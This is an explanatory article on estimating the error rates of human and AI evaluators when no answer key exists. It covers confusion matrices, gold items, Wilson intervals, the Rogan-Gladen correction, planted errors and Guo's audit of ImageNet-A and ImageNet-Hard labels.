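# Estimating evaluator error rates when ground truth is unavailable

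## What an evaluator's error rate is and why it is hard to measure

An evaluator, or rater, is a person who judges items, for example by marking a chatbot's answers right or wrong, choosing the better of two translations, or looking for signs of disease on X-rays. A rater's accuracy is the share of their judgments that match the truth, and their error rate is the share that don't. With an answer key, anyone can calculate the error rate by counting mistakes. Often there is no key, because people tend to ask for human judgment when no record or instrument can settle the question. Medical researchers met this problem early. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) cites a survey in which about a third of the articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined gold standard, or error-free method to compare the test with.

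Suppose a company gives a rater 1,000 answers from an AI system, and she marks 200 of them, or 20%, as wrong. Without an answer key, the company can't tell from that figure how accurate the system or the rater is, though the system may in fact err 20% of the time.

### The four outcomes of a judgment

To see why, pretend for a moment that the key exists and that her judgments fall out as follows.

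| | Rater marks it wrong | Rater marks it right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is faulty | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Answer is sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. Of the 1,000 answers, 200 are truly faulty, a prevalence of 20%. The rater is right on 120 + 720 = 840 of them, so her accuracy is 84% and her error rate is 16%. She catches 120 of the 200 faulty answers, a sensitivity of 60%, and misses the other 80, a miss rate of 40%. She also flags 80 of the 800 sound answers, a false-alarm rate of 10%, so her specificity is 90%. She makes 80 errors of each kind, but her miss rate is four times her false-alarm rate because there are only a quarter as many faulty answers as sound ones.

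She flagged 200 answers, which happens to be exactly the number of faulty ones, but two in five of her flags were on sound answers. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, described this effect in mass health surveys. The sick people an examination misses partly offset the healthy people it wrongly flags, so the count can be close to the truth even when many individual diagnoses are wrong.

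Accuracy can also overstate how well an evaluator detects errors. When 95% of answers are correct, a rater who approves everything unread is 95% accurate but catches no errors. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had AI models grade one another on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have done nearly as well. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), four automatic evaluators judged whether AI agents had kept to policy on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service requests. Their weighted agreement with human labels was between 0.595 and 0.672, lower than the 0.688 scored by a rule that always answers "compliant".

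### Why one rater's answers cannot reveal that rater's error rate

A rater flags an answer either because it is faulty and she catches it, or because it is sound and she raises a false alarm. Adding the two gives the flag rate, q:

q = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

For the table above, that is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. The equation comes from disease screening. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the proportion of tests that come back positive is a bad estimate of the proportion of people who are ill. Choi and colleagues use the same equation for the rate at which a judge accepts an AI system's answers.

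The company in the example sees q and none of the three quantities on the right. Very different raters produce the same 20%:

| Rater | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flag rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Misses half of the faulty answers | 40% | 50% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Raises only false alarms | 0% | undefined | 20% | 20% | 80% |
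| Flags one answer in five at random | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Gets every answer backwards | 80% | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

An evaluator that flags 20% of items could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Walter and Irwig explain the difficulty by counting unknowns. With one rater and one set of items, there are three unknowns (prevalence, false-alarm rate and miss rate), but the data provide only one independent number, because once the total is fixed, the number of flagged items determines the number of unflagged ones. Solving for any one of the unknowns requires getting the other two from another source.

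If we assume that a working rater flags faulty answers more readily than sound ones, we can rule out the last two rows, but the first three remain possible. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) proves that a continuum of error rates remains possible under this assumption, even when every item also has a score from a predictive model. In the paper's example, the chance that the annotator marks an item positive rises with the score from 35% to 65%. An annotator with miss and false-alarm rates of 20% each produces that pattern if the true share of positives rises from 25% to 75%. An annotator with rates of 10% each produces exactly the same pattern if the true share rises from about 31% to 69%. The labels therefore can't show which annotator produced them, even though the second makes half as many mistakes.

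Collecting more items does not help either. A million answers would determine the 20% to within a small fraction of a percentage point, but every row of the table would still fit the data. A cleverer algorithm does not solve the problem either. One common procedure estimates the true labels by majority vote, uses them to estimate each worker's errors, revises the labels and repeats. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) points out that with one label per item, the majority vote is that label, so the procedure estimates every worker's error rate as zero.

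The flag rate constrains sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, but only very loosely. It is a weighted average of the two, so it must lie between them. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an observed rate of 30%. If specificity is above 70%, meaning the false-alarm rate is below 30%, sensitivity must be at least 30%. Likewise, a rater who flags 20% of answers and has a false-alarm rate below 20% must catch at least 20% of the faulty ones.

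### Getting the same answer and getting the right one

Yerushalmy compared four kinds of chest X-ray to find which was best at detecting tuberculosis. To do this, he needed to know which people were positive, but he could learn that only by using one of the kinds he was comparing, a problem he called "a vicious circle". The usual solution was to declare one technique the standard, but his readers disagreed even about films made with that technique. Five experts read the same 1,256 standard films, and the number each called positive ranged from 50 to 100. At most one of those counts can match the true total, and a reader with the correct total might still have picked the wrong films.

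His readers also reread the standard films two to three months after finishing the first round. Of the films that one reader called positive the second time, he had missed 22% the first time. This is a failure of reliability, which means getting the same answer again, whether from the same rater or another. Validity means getting the right answer. Reliability is much easier to study because it requires only repeated ratings, not an answer key. However, repeating the ratings doesn't show which of the two readings was correct.

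A rater can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an annotator who lacks medical knowledge and twice labels as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. In another example, two annotators make the same mistake about a claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, so even comparing their labels would not reveal the error.

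The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US regulator's advice to makers of medical tests, reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present. When a test is compared with anything else, the same calculations give only "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", because two tests can agree well and both be poor. Walter and Irwig warn against using a senior clinician as the standard on the assumption that the senior is always right, at least relative to junior students. If the senior errs on 10% of cases and a junior never does, the comparison gives the junior a 10% error rate.

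### What "truth" can mean

So far we have treated each answer as either faulty or sound. What counts as faulty depends on the task, so an error rate means little without a definition of "faulty" for that task.

Some questions have factual answers that don't depend on the rater's opinion, such as whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, or whether a software tool ran or failed. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that a program or one careful person can often check such answers directly. Even then, whether a rater is wrong depends on exactly what was asked. Yerushalmy counted a person as positive if the X-ray showed evidence suggestive of tuberculosis, which is different from having tuberculosis. A reader who reports a suspicious shadow that turns out to be a flaw in the film is correct by that definition but wrong about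 the patient.

In much evaluation work, the truth is the correct application of a written standard, such as whether an answer breaks a given policy or contradicts its sources. The same verdict can therefore be an error under one standard and correct under another. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that were supposed to rest on source passages. The experimenters tried to induce a particular false claim and labelled each answer by whether it made that claim, but the judges were told to flag any factual error against the passages. Human reviewers looked at 25 apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones: 22 answers contained some other error, 2 were mislabelled, and 1 was unclear.

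A third kind of truth is a person's own settled preference. If a rater says which of two replies she likes better, or whether a remark offends her, no outside fact can prove her wrong. She can still slip through haste or misreading, so the natural definition of an error is a judgment she would reject on a second look. Chew and colleagues apply both this definition and the more usual one, departure from the consensus, to one dataset. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their judgments in writing. Two months later, they reviewed the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. In the fitted models, a typical annotator departed from the consensus about 18% of the time and later rejected her own label about 7% of the time. For the same people doing the same task, the error rate is less than half as high when errors are defined by the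 annotator's own second look rather than by consensus.

### Where the number matters for AI

Developers train AI systems on human judgments and test them against human judgments, so raters' mistakes end up in both the models and the scores. Automated graders are also usually checked against human labels. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* reports that an AI judge on tau2-bench passed 39.9% of the episodes that humans had failed on task correctness, and failed only 1.8% of those that humans had passed. These figures are the judge's error rates only if the human labels are correct. If a human wrongly passes a bad episode and the judge fails it, the disagreement is counted as the judge's error. This could well happen on tau2-bench, where the human annotators also found policy compliance hard to judge.

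People also check AI output, and there the miss rate matters most. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If the company's reviewers had the same rates, then by the flag-rate equation they would flag 20% of the answers when about 29% were faulty, and they would miss more than half of the faulty ones.

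### What can break the deadlock

The extra information has to come from outside one rater's single pass through the items. An organisation can mix in gold items, whose answers it already knows, or plant errors and see which ones reviewers find. It can pay better judges, usually experts, to adjudicate a sample. Asking the same person twice is cheap and reveals inconsistency. Several raters can also judge the same items, so that their overlap and agreement can be studied and statistical models of the hidden truth can be fitted. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed such a model for patient records. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that even two fallible tests can be enough if they cover two populations with different prevalences. Within a single population, by Walter and Irwig's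 count, two raters leave five unknowns but only three independent frequencies to estimate them from, while three raters leave seven of each. Three is therefore the smallest panel whose answers could determine all the unknowns, provided that its members do not tend to err on the same items.

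## Items with known answers, and correcting results with them

The most direct way to estimate a rater's error rate is to mix gold questions, whose answers are already known, into her ordinary work without telling her which they are. Her accuracy on them is an estimate of her accuracy on the rest. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes gold questions as a fundamental quality control in crowdsourcing, the practice of paying many people online to do small tasks. An organisation can also use gold questions to correct a rater's results. If it knows what share of faulty answers she misses and what share of sound ones she wrongly flags, it can calculate the share that is actually faulty from the share she flagged.

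### Scoring a rater on gold items

The organisation first finds items whose answers are well established by a record, a calculation or long examination by experts. It places them at random points in the rater's queue, in the same format as the other items, because the test works only if she takes the same care over them. When she has finished, someone counts her correct answers and calculates how much the score could have varied by chance.

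Suppose she gets 45 of 50 gold items right. The estimate of her accuracy is 90%, but another 50 items would probably have produced a slightly different score. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. It contains every true accuracy from which the observed score lies no more than 1.96 standard errors away, the usual limit for 95% confidence. Its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

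where p is the score, n is the number of gold items and z is 1.96. For 45 out of 50, this comes to (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or about 79% to 96%. Her error rate could therefore be as low as 4% or as high as 21%. With 450 right out of 500, the interval would shrink to between 87% and 92%.

An evaluator who gets every test item right may still have a nonzero error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of getting n items right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 items without a mistake, the evaluator's error rate could still be about 6%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 items without a mistake.

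One overall score also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. If a fifth of the 50 gold items are faulty, as in the company's ordinary work, there are 10 faulty items and 40 sound ones. Her five mistakes could all be misses, which would be half of the faulty items, or all false alarms, which would be one in eight of the sound items. Sensitivity can be estimated only from faulty items and the false alarm rate only from sound ones, so the gold set needs enough of both. If she catches 6 of 10 faulty items, the Wilson interval for her sensitivity runs from 31% to 83%. If she catches 30 of 50, it runs from 46% to 72%.

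The company can get those 50 faulty items by making half of a 100-item gold set faulty, but the raw score on that set won't estimate a rater's accuracy in ordinary work. The rater in the first section's table, who catches 60% of faulty answers and passes 90% of sound ones, would score 75%. Weighting her two rates by the shares of faulty and sound answers in her ordinary work gives her accuracy there, which is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%.

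Companies also use gold scores to dismiss weak raters, which inflates the scores of those who stay. Suppose that every rater in a large pool is 85% accurate, that each answers 20 gold items, and that the company keeps those with at least 16 right. The raters it keeps differ from the rest only by luck, so they average almost 88% on those items but would average 85% on a fresh set.

Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or about 32 for 1,000 labels. The rule comes from research on tasks such as guessing a product's price. That many gold items may be enough to decide how much weight each worker's guesses deserve, but as the intervals above show, it leaves any one rater's error rate very uncertain.

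### Easy items, wrong answers and raters who spot the test

People choose gold items because the answers are clear, and clear items tend to be easy. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked online workers to draw a box around every face in photographs that contained as many as 14 faces. Both the workers' accuracy and the share of faces they found fell consistently as the number of faces rose. A gold set of photographs with one or two faces would therefore overstate how well these workers perform on photographs of crowds.

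The obvious remedy, choosing harder gold items, risks selecting mislabelled ones, because an item that everyone gets "wrong" may have the wrong answer attached. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measures how often this happens in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. According to ReImageNet, the more thorough of two independent relabellings of the 50,000 validation images, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the images and found 1,892 for which every classifier disagreed with the original label. Among the 1,833 of these with a settled answer, 61% of the original labels were wrong. In general, each time a stricter screen halved the number of images left, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. An organisation that used the images every classifier failed as difficult gold items would mark raters against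 mostly wrong answers.

Hard items with secure answers exist, but finding them takes extra checking. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. These images were still hard for 36 other classifiers, which averaged 44% on them, compared with 79% on all the validation images.

Even a few wrong answers in the key distort the scores. On a yes-or-no task, if a share g of the gold answers is wrong and the rater's own mistakes are unrelated to the key's, a rater with accuracy a scores

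a(1 − g) + (1 − a)g

If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect rater scores 95% and a rater who is 90% accurate scores 86%. If a rater tends to make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key, her score will be too high instead of too low. A gold item that many otherwise good raters fail is worth rechecking before it counts against them.

Raters can also learn which items are being used to test them. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that an organisation with only a small pool of gold questions has to repeat them, and workers notice and flag them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini describe an attack in which colluding workers exploit the small size of the gold set, and report that it is easy to carry out.

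When the set of gold items is small, workers can identify them by comparing which items they have seen. Suppose 100 workers judge 3,000 ordinary items, with three workers to each item, and every worker also gets 10 gold items from a pool of 20. Two workers will have about 5 gold items in common but only about 2 ordinary ones, so an item they have both seen is probably gold. If a third worker joins them, an item all three have seen is almost certainly gold. If they take care over those items and rush the rest, their gold scores will overstate their accuracy. With a pool of 1,000 gold items, two workers would usually have none in common.

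Programmatic gold provides such a large pool by having a program generate gold items, so that people don't have to write each one by hand. For example, the program might replace a correct phone number in a verified business listing with a wrong one. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research finding that this raises the proportion of gold questions without raising costs. However, the program produces only the mistakes its designers thought of, and errors planted by hand have the same weakness.

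Some organisations don't keep gold items secret and tell workers straight away how they did on each one. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested this "visible gold" on the face-labelling task, along with paying per face, paying bonuses, splitting up the work and having workers improve one another's boxes. Only visible gold improved quality, and its best version, which added warnings and bonuses, raised accuracy by 7.5% over the baseline. But workers learn from the feedback, so their early scores may understate how well they do later.

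### Golden questions when people may disagree

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two replies. Thoughtful people often disagree about which reply is better, so few of these questions have a certain answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to choose gold items for this kind of work. In one of their models, an annotator pays attention to a share θ of the questions and flips a coin on the others. If a share p of attentive people would prefer the first reply, the annotator picks it with probability

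θp + (1 − θ)/2

When 95% of attentive people prefer the first reply, a fully attentive annotator picks it 95% of the time, and one who pays attention half the time and guesses otherwise picks it 72.5% of the time. When only 55% prefer it, the figures are 55% and 52.5%, so measuring the half-attentive annotator's attention with the same precision would take about 100 times as many questions. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend golden questions with near-certain answers. They also recommend making these questions look like the ordinary ones, so that annotators treat both alike.

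To find such questions, they use a reward model, an AI system that predicts which of two replies people will prefer. They rank the questions by how far the predicted probability is from 50% and take the most certain ones, which experts can then check. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model's predictions matched the human choices on more than 90% of the tenth of questions it was most certain about.

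Liu and colleagues then compared golden questions with a standard attention check, a question that tells the annotator which option to select. They recruited 90 annotators through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. For each kind of check, they compared people who got every check right with people who made at least one mistake. The two groups differed more in their accuracy on ordinary questions when the checks were golden questions. This is good evidence that golden questions are better at finding careless annotators. But an annotator's score on golden questions may differ from their accuracy on ordinary ones, because someone who chooses well when one reply is plainly better may choose badly when the difference is subtle. The reward model also learned from human choices, so its confidence in an answer may reflect a common human bias.

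Paying annotators for good scores on golden questions can make adding more questions less effective. If an annotator earns a bonus for passing a test made of these questions, and knows that the test has become more reliable, she can relax until she is only just above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the result, pass or fail, then shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. It would shrink exponentially if her effort stayed at a fixed level above the mark. By the first formula, going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of only about 2.4. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

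### Correcting a result with the measured error rates

Gold items supply the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, which are two of the three unknowns in the flag-rate equation. Anyone can then rearrange the equation, in which q is the flag rate, to find the third, the prevalence:

q − false-alarm rate = prevalence × (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

true rate = (q − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

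*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* describes this method, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose a rater flags 20% of answers, catches 71% of faulty ones and never flags a sound one. The flagged answers are then 71% of the faulty ones, so the true rate of faulty answers is 0.20 / 0.71, or about 28%. For the rater who catches 60% of faulty answers and flags 10% of sound ones, the corrected rate is (20 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 20%, the same as the rate she reported.

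The correction can also produce impossible results. If the second rater flagged only 8% of answers, her corrected rate would be −4%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, write that this happens often. Ausvet warns in its online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, that a result below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. The assumed rates may be wrong, or the true rate may be so low that chance alone pushed the estimate below zero.

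Izbicki and colleagues' main objection is that the formula treats the error rates as known, when in practice they are estimates from a limited number of cases. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common interval methods also treat sensitivity and specificity as exact. Rogan and Gladen's own interval allows for uncertainty in them, but it relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly.

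Choi and colleagues give an approximate variance that includes all three sources of uncertainty. With p for prevalence, s for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate, it is

(1 / (s − f)²) × [ q(1 − q)/M + p²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ]

where M is the number of ordinary items, n₁ the number of faulty gold items and n₀ the number of sound ones. Take the rater with 60% sensitivity and 10% false alarms, and suppose the company measured each rate on 50 gold items before she judged 1,000 answers. The standard error comes to 7.8 percentage points, so the corrected rate of 20% has a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 35%. Having her judge a million answers would hardly help, since that shrinks only the first of the three terms. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because 80% of the answers are sound and a small mistake about how she treats them affects the total a lot.

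Checking a random sample of the answers directly would have been simpler and more precise here. If experts had checked 100 of the 1,000 answers at random instead of 100 gold items, their estimate of the faulty share would have had a standard error of only about 4 points. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches for AI judges. Calibrating the judge would have required fewer human labels than checking the model's answers directly in only 6 of 56 judge-model pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. The correction makes more sense when an organisation can reuse the measured rates for many batches of work, provided the rates stay the same.

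The formula also magnifies small errors when sensitivity is close to the false-alarm rate. With 15% sensitivity and 10% false alarms, a one-point change in the flag rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. As Edwards and colleagues explain, if sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, the denominator is zero and the flag rate is the same whatever the prevalence.

### The audit of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard

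Guo's audit used both gold items and the correction. It started from a suspicion that benchmarks made of images that classifiers fail may include mislabeled images as well as difficult ones, because a classifier also appears to fail when the label is wrong. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one classifier got wrong, and ImageNet-Hard consists of images that another, CLIP, got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops.

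About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, so Guo could check most of that half against ReImageNet. For 32% of the 5,464 images with a settled answer, none of the labels the benchmark accepts was correct. No independent relabelling existed for ImageNet-A or for the rest of ImageNet-Hard, which is mainly sketches and photographs of household objects from the ObjectNet collection. For these, Guo relied on one volunteer and two AI judges.

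The volunteer judged whether labels were right for 200 images from ImageNet-A and 200 from the rest of ImageNet-Hard, without seeing any model's opinion. These were mixed with 20 repeats and 30 known-truth controls, which were ImageNet images on which the two relabellings agreed. Half of the controls had correct labels and half had wrong ones. The volunteer gave a definite answer on 29 of the controls and was right on 25 of those (86%). The volunteer accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels, a miss rate of 29%, and rejected none of the 15 correct ones.

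Guo then corrected the annotator's results, using a sensitivity of 71% and a false-alarm rate of zero.

| Images | Definite answers | Labels judged wrong | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 140 | 10% | 14% |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 143 | 41% | 57% |
| of which sketches | 96 | 34% | 48% |
| of which ObjectNet | 32 | 66% | 92% |

The ObjectNet figure is doubtful because its labels record what the photographer set up, so a "wrong" label may name an object that is present but unrecognisable. For ImageNet-Hard as a whole, including the half checked against ReImageNet, the estimate is 36% without the correction and 44% with it.

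These estimates are imprecise because there were so few controls. Guo's interval for the 57% runs from 40% to 90%. With 4 misses in 14 items, the Wilson interval for the true miss rate is 12% to 55%. The annotator raised no false alarms on 15 items, but by the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as roughly 20%. If it were 10%, the corrected rate for ImageNet-A would be zero instead of 14%, and the figure for the rest of ImageNet-Hard would be 51%.

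The controls were also easier than the images under audit. The annotator answered "unclear" to 1 control in 30, but to 117 of the 400 audited images. Roughly 5,400 labels are marked wrong in ReImageNet, but Guo took the wrong-label controls only from the 3,000 or so that are also marked wrong in the other relabelling. The annotator may well have missed more than 29% of the wrong labels in the audit itself. The uncorrected share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7% to 37% for ImageNet-A and from 29% to 57% for the rest of ImageNet-Hard, depending on whether the unclear images are all correctly or all wrongly labelled.

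The AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, covered a larger sample. Guo counted a label as wrong only if both judges rejected it, then used the volunteer's answers to estimate the judges' error rates and correct for them. This worked well for the rest of ImageNet-Hard, where the correction raised the estimated share of wrong labels from 30.5% to 39%, close to the volunteer's 41%.

The correction broke down for ImageNet-A. The judges flagged 4% of the labels there, but caught only 1 of the 14 that the volunteer had called wrong. Their sensitivity was 7%, only about 6 points above their false-alarm rate. Dividing by that small gap gave a corrected rate of 43%, with an interval from 16% to 70%, when the volunteer had found 10%. The result depended on a single image. If the judges had caught 2 of the 14, the same formula would have given about 19%, and if they had caught none, it would have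 given a negative number. Guo marked the estimate as unstable and instead reported the volunteer's 10%, which is no higher than the rate of wrong labels in ImageNet itself.

### Why error rates may not carry over to other items

The correction requires, as Choi and colleagues state, that the faulty gold items be representative of the faulty items in the ordinary work, and the sound gold items of the sound ones. The prevalence of faulty items can differ between the two. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of blatant errors and 30% of subtle ones, and never raises a false alarm. On a gold set with equal numbers of each kind of error, her sensitivity is 60%. If she then reviews a batch in which 30% of the answers contain errors, all of them subtle, she will flag 9% of the answers. Dividing by the 60% sensitivity gives an estimated error rate of 15%, half the true rate, because she catches only 30%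 of the errors in this batch.

Guo's judges show how large such differences can be. The correct answers come from ReImageNet for the first four rows below and from the volunteer for the last two.

| Images | Wrong labels the judges caught | Judges' flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 47% | 68% |
| ImageNet images that eight classifiers all got wrong | 66% | 83% |
| ImageNet images that pass ImageNet-Hard's screen | 72% | 90% |
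| ImageNet images within ImageNet-Hard | 40% | 76% |
| Other images within ImageNet-Hard | 65% | 84% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 33% |

Guo tested the correction with error rates from the wrong pool of images. In a sample of ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images, 32.4% of the labels are wrong according to ReImageNet, and the judges flagged about 17%. Error rates from the images that eight classifiers all got wrong gave a corrected figure of only 5.8%. The judges had wrongly flagged about 14% of the correct labels on those images, so subtracting that rate removed most of the 17%. Rates from random ImageNet images gave exactly 32.4%, but partly by luck, because they overstated how many wrong labels the judges would catch and understated their false alarms, and the two errors cancelled out. On ImageNet-A, rates from the four ImageNet pools gave corrected figures between 0% and 3%, well below the volunteer's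 10%.

Guo found a similar problem when predicting the share of wrong labels from how few images pass a screen. A curve fitted to ImageNet was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for two new families of classifiers on the same images. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, the curve predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong would be mislabelled, but 67% were. Guo recommends recalibrating on a labelled sample from any new pool.

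The safest gold items are a random sample of the work itself, with answers that experts establish afterwards. This takes a lot of expert work when faults are rare. If 5% of items are faulty, experts would have to check about 1,000 to find 50 on which to measure a rater's sensitivity.

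## Planted errors and the share that reviewers miss

An organisation can create 50 faulty items instead of searching for them in ordinary work. It adds mistakes to work it believes is sound, gives the result to reviewers and estimates their miss rate as the share of planted mistakes they don't find. Planting errors also suits long documents, where a reviewer searches for an unknown number of errors instead of marking one item right or wrong. O'Beirne (2008) notes in *Facing the Facts*, a paper on spreadsheet errors, that software teams sometimes seed programs with known defects to measure how efficient their reviews are.

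### Building the test

The material should be as sound as possible before errors are planted, because a reviewer who reports an existing error is right. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, started from three published reports of clinical trials. They removed the authors' names and changed the titles, which made the papers harder to recognise.

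Next, the experimenters insert errors of known types. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, planted ten errors in each of five medical papers by breaking reporting guidelines, which set out what a study report should contain. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, listed 97 mistakes that a physicist could make in calculations such as radiation doses. Nusrat then planted one error, either from this list or a slip of arithmetic, in each of a set of worked calculations for AI models to check. With one error per copy, any difference in how reviewers treat the altered and original versions must come from that error or from chance.

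Someone then has to confirm that the change is a real error and that it matters. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and used AI models to add one methodological flaw to each, such as letting test data leak into training. People with graduate training in the field reviewed 210 of the pairs of original and altered designs. They first compared the two designs without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. They accepted the flaw in 166 pairs, or 79%. In most of the other pairs, they agreed that the experiment had changed, but not that it was clearly worse.

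Ebadian and colleagues deliberately included many pairs that strong AI models got wrong. After adjusting for this, they estimate that 86% of the flaws in the whole benchmark are valid. Even a perfect reviewer would be marked as missing the other 14%, and these doubtful flaws are concentrated among the apparent misses. The human reviewers accepted only 66% of the flaws that all three of the strongest models missed, but 93% of those that at least two of the three caught. A planted error that nobody finds is therefore worth rechecking, as is a gold item that everyone fails.

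Each altered item also needs an untouched copy as a control, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything would seem to catch every error. A company might take 100 answers that experts have confirmed are sound and make a faulty copy of each. Half the reviewers get faulty copies of the first 50 answers and originals of the rest, and the other half get the reverse, so nobody sees both versions of an answer. If a reviewer flags 30 of her 50 faulty copies and 5 of her 50 originals, her miss rate is 40% and her false-alarm rate is 10%.

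Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested automated checks rather than people, but their results show why controls matter. They studied a text-to-SQL system, which answers plain-language questions by writing database queries. A confidence score built from several checks determines whether the system shows an answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in correct answers, and also scored the unchanged answers as controls. Fixed software rules check for four of the kinds, and an AI judge looks for the other four.

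| Planted error | Faulty copies withheld | Originals withheld | Of originals not withheld, number withheld once faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds covered by fixed rules, such as a table that doesn't exist | 100% | 35–40% | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong time window | 90% | 42% | 32 of 35 |
| Wrong aggregate | 75% | 38% | 26 of 37 |
| Flipped intent | 75% | 33% | 29 of 40 |
| Partial answer | 70% | 33% | 28 of 40 |

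More than a third of the original answers never reached the user, so many of the copies with planted errors would have been withheld even without them. The last column excludes those answers.

The experimenters should also decide in advance what counts as finding an error, because a reviewer can flag a faulty item for the wrong reason, or notice the error and approve the item anyway. Both happened in Venkat and Anjali's test. The score withheld 70% of the partial answers, but the check for partial answers fired on only 55% of them. The AI judge noticed 58 of the 60 wrong aggregates, but 11 of those 58 answers still passed. With human reviewers, someone usually has to read their comments and decide which errors they reported. Schroter and colleagues had two researchers do this independently, without knowing who wrote each review or what training the reviewer had received. Their counts agreed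 closely (correlation 0.91).

The results should give the miss rate for each type of error and the false-alarm rate on the controls. They shouldn't be used to predict what share of alarms will be right in ordinary work, because experimenters often plant errors in half of the items, and real errors may be much rarer. In Nusrat's study of 12 models, seven raised more false alarms than the other five. Nusrat estimates that if 1% of real calculations were wrong and these seven saw only the final results, at most 9% of their alarms would point to a real error.

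### What journal reviewers missed

To find out whether training helps reviewers, Schroter and colleagues put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. After the first paper, one randomly chosen group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-taught course and a third had no training.

Reviewers failed to report most of the major errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which are miss rates of 71%, 70% and 67%. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on academic publishing, reports that reviewers found about one of the five minor errors on average. The miss rates for the second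 and third papers are probably slightly too low, because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

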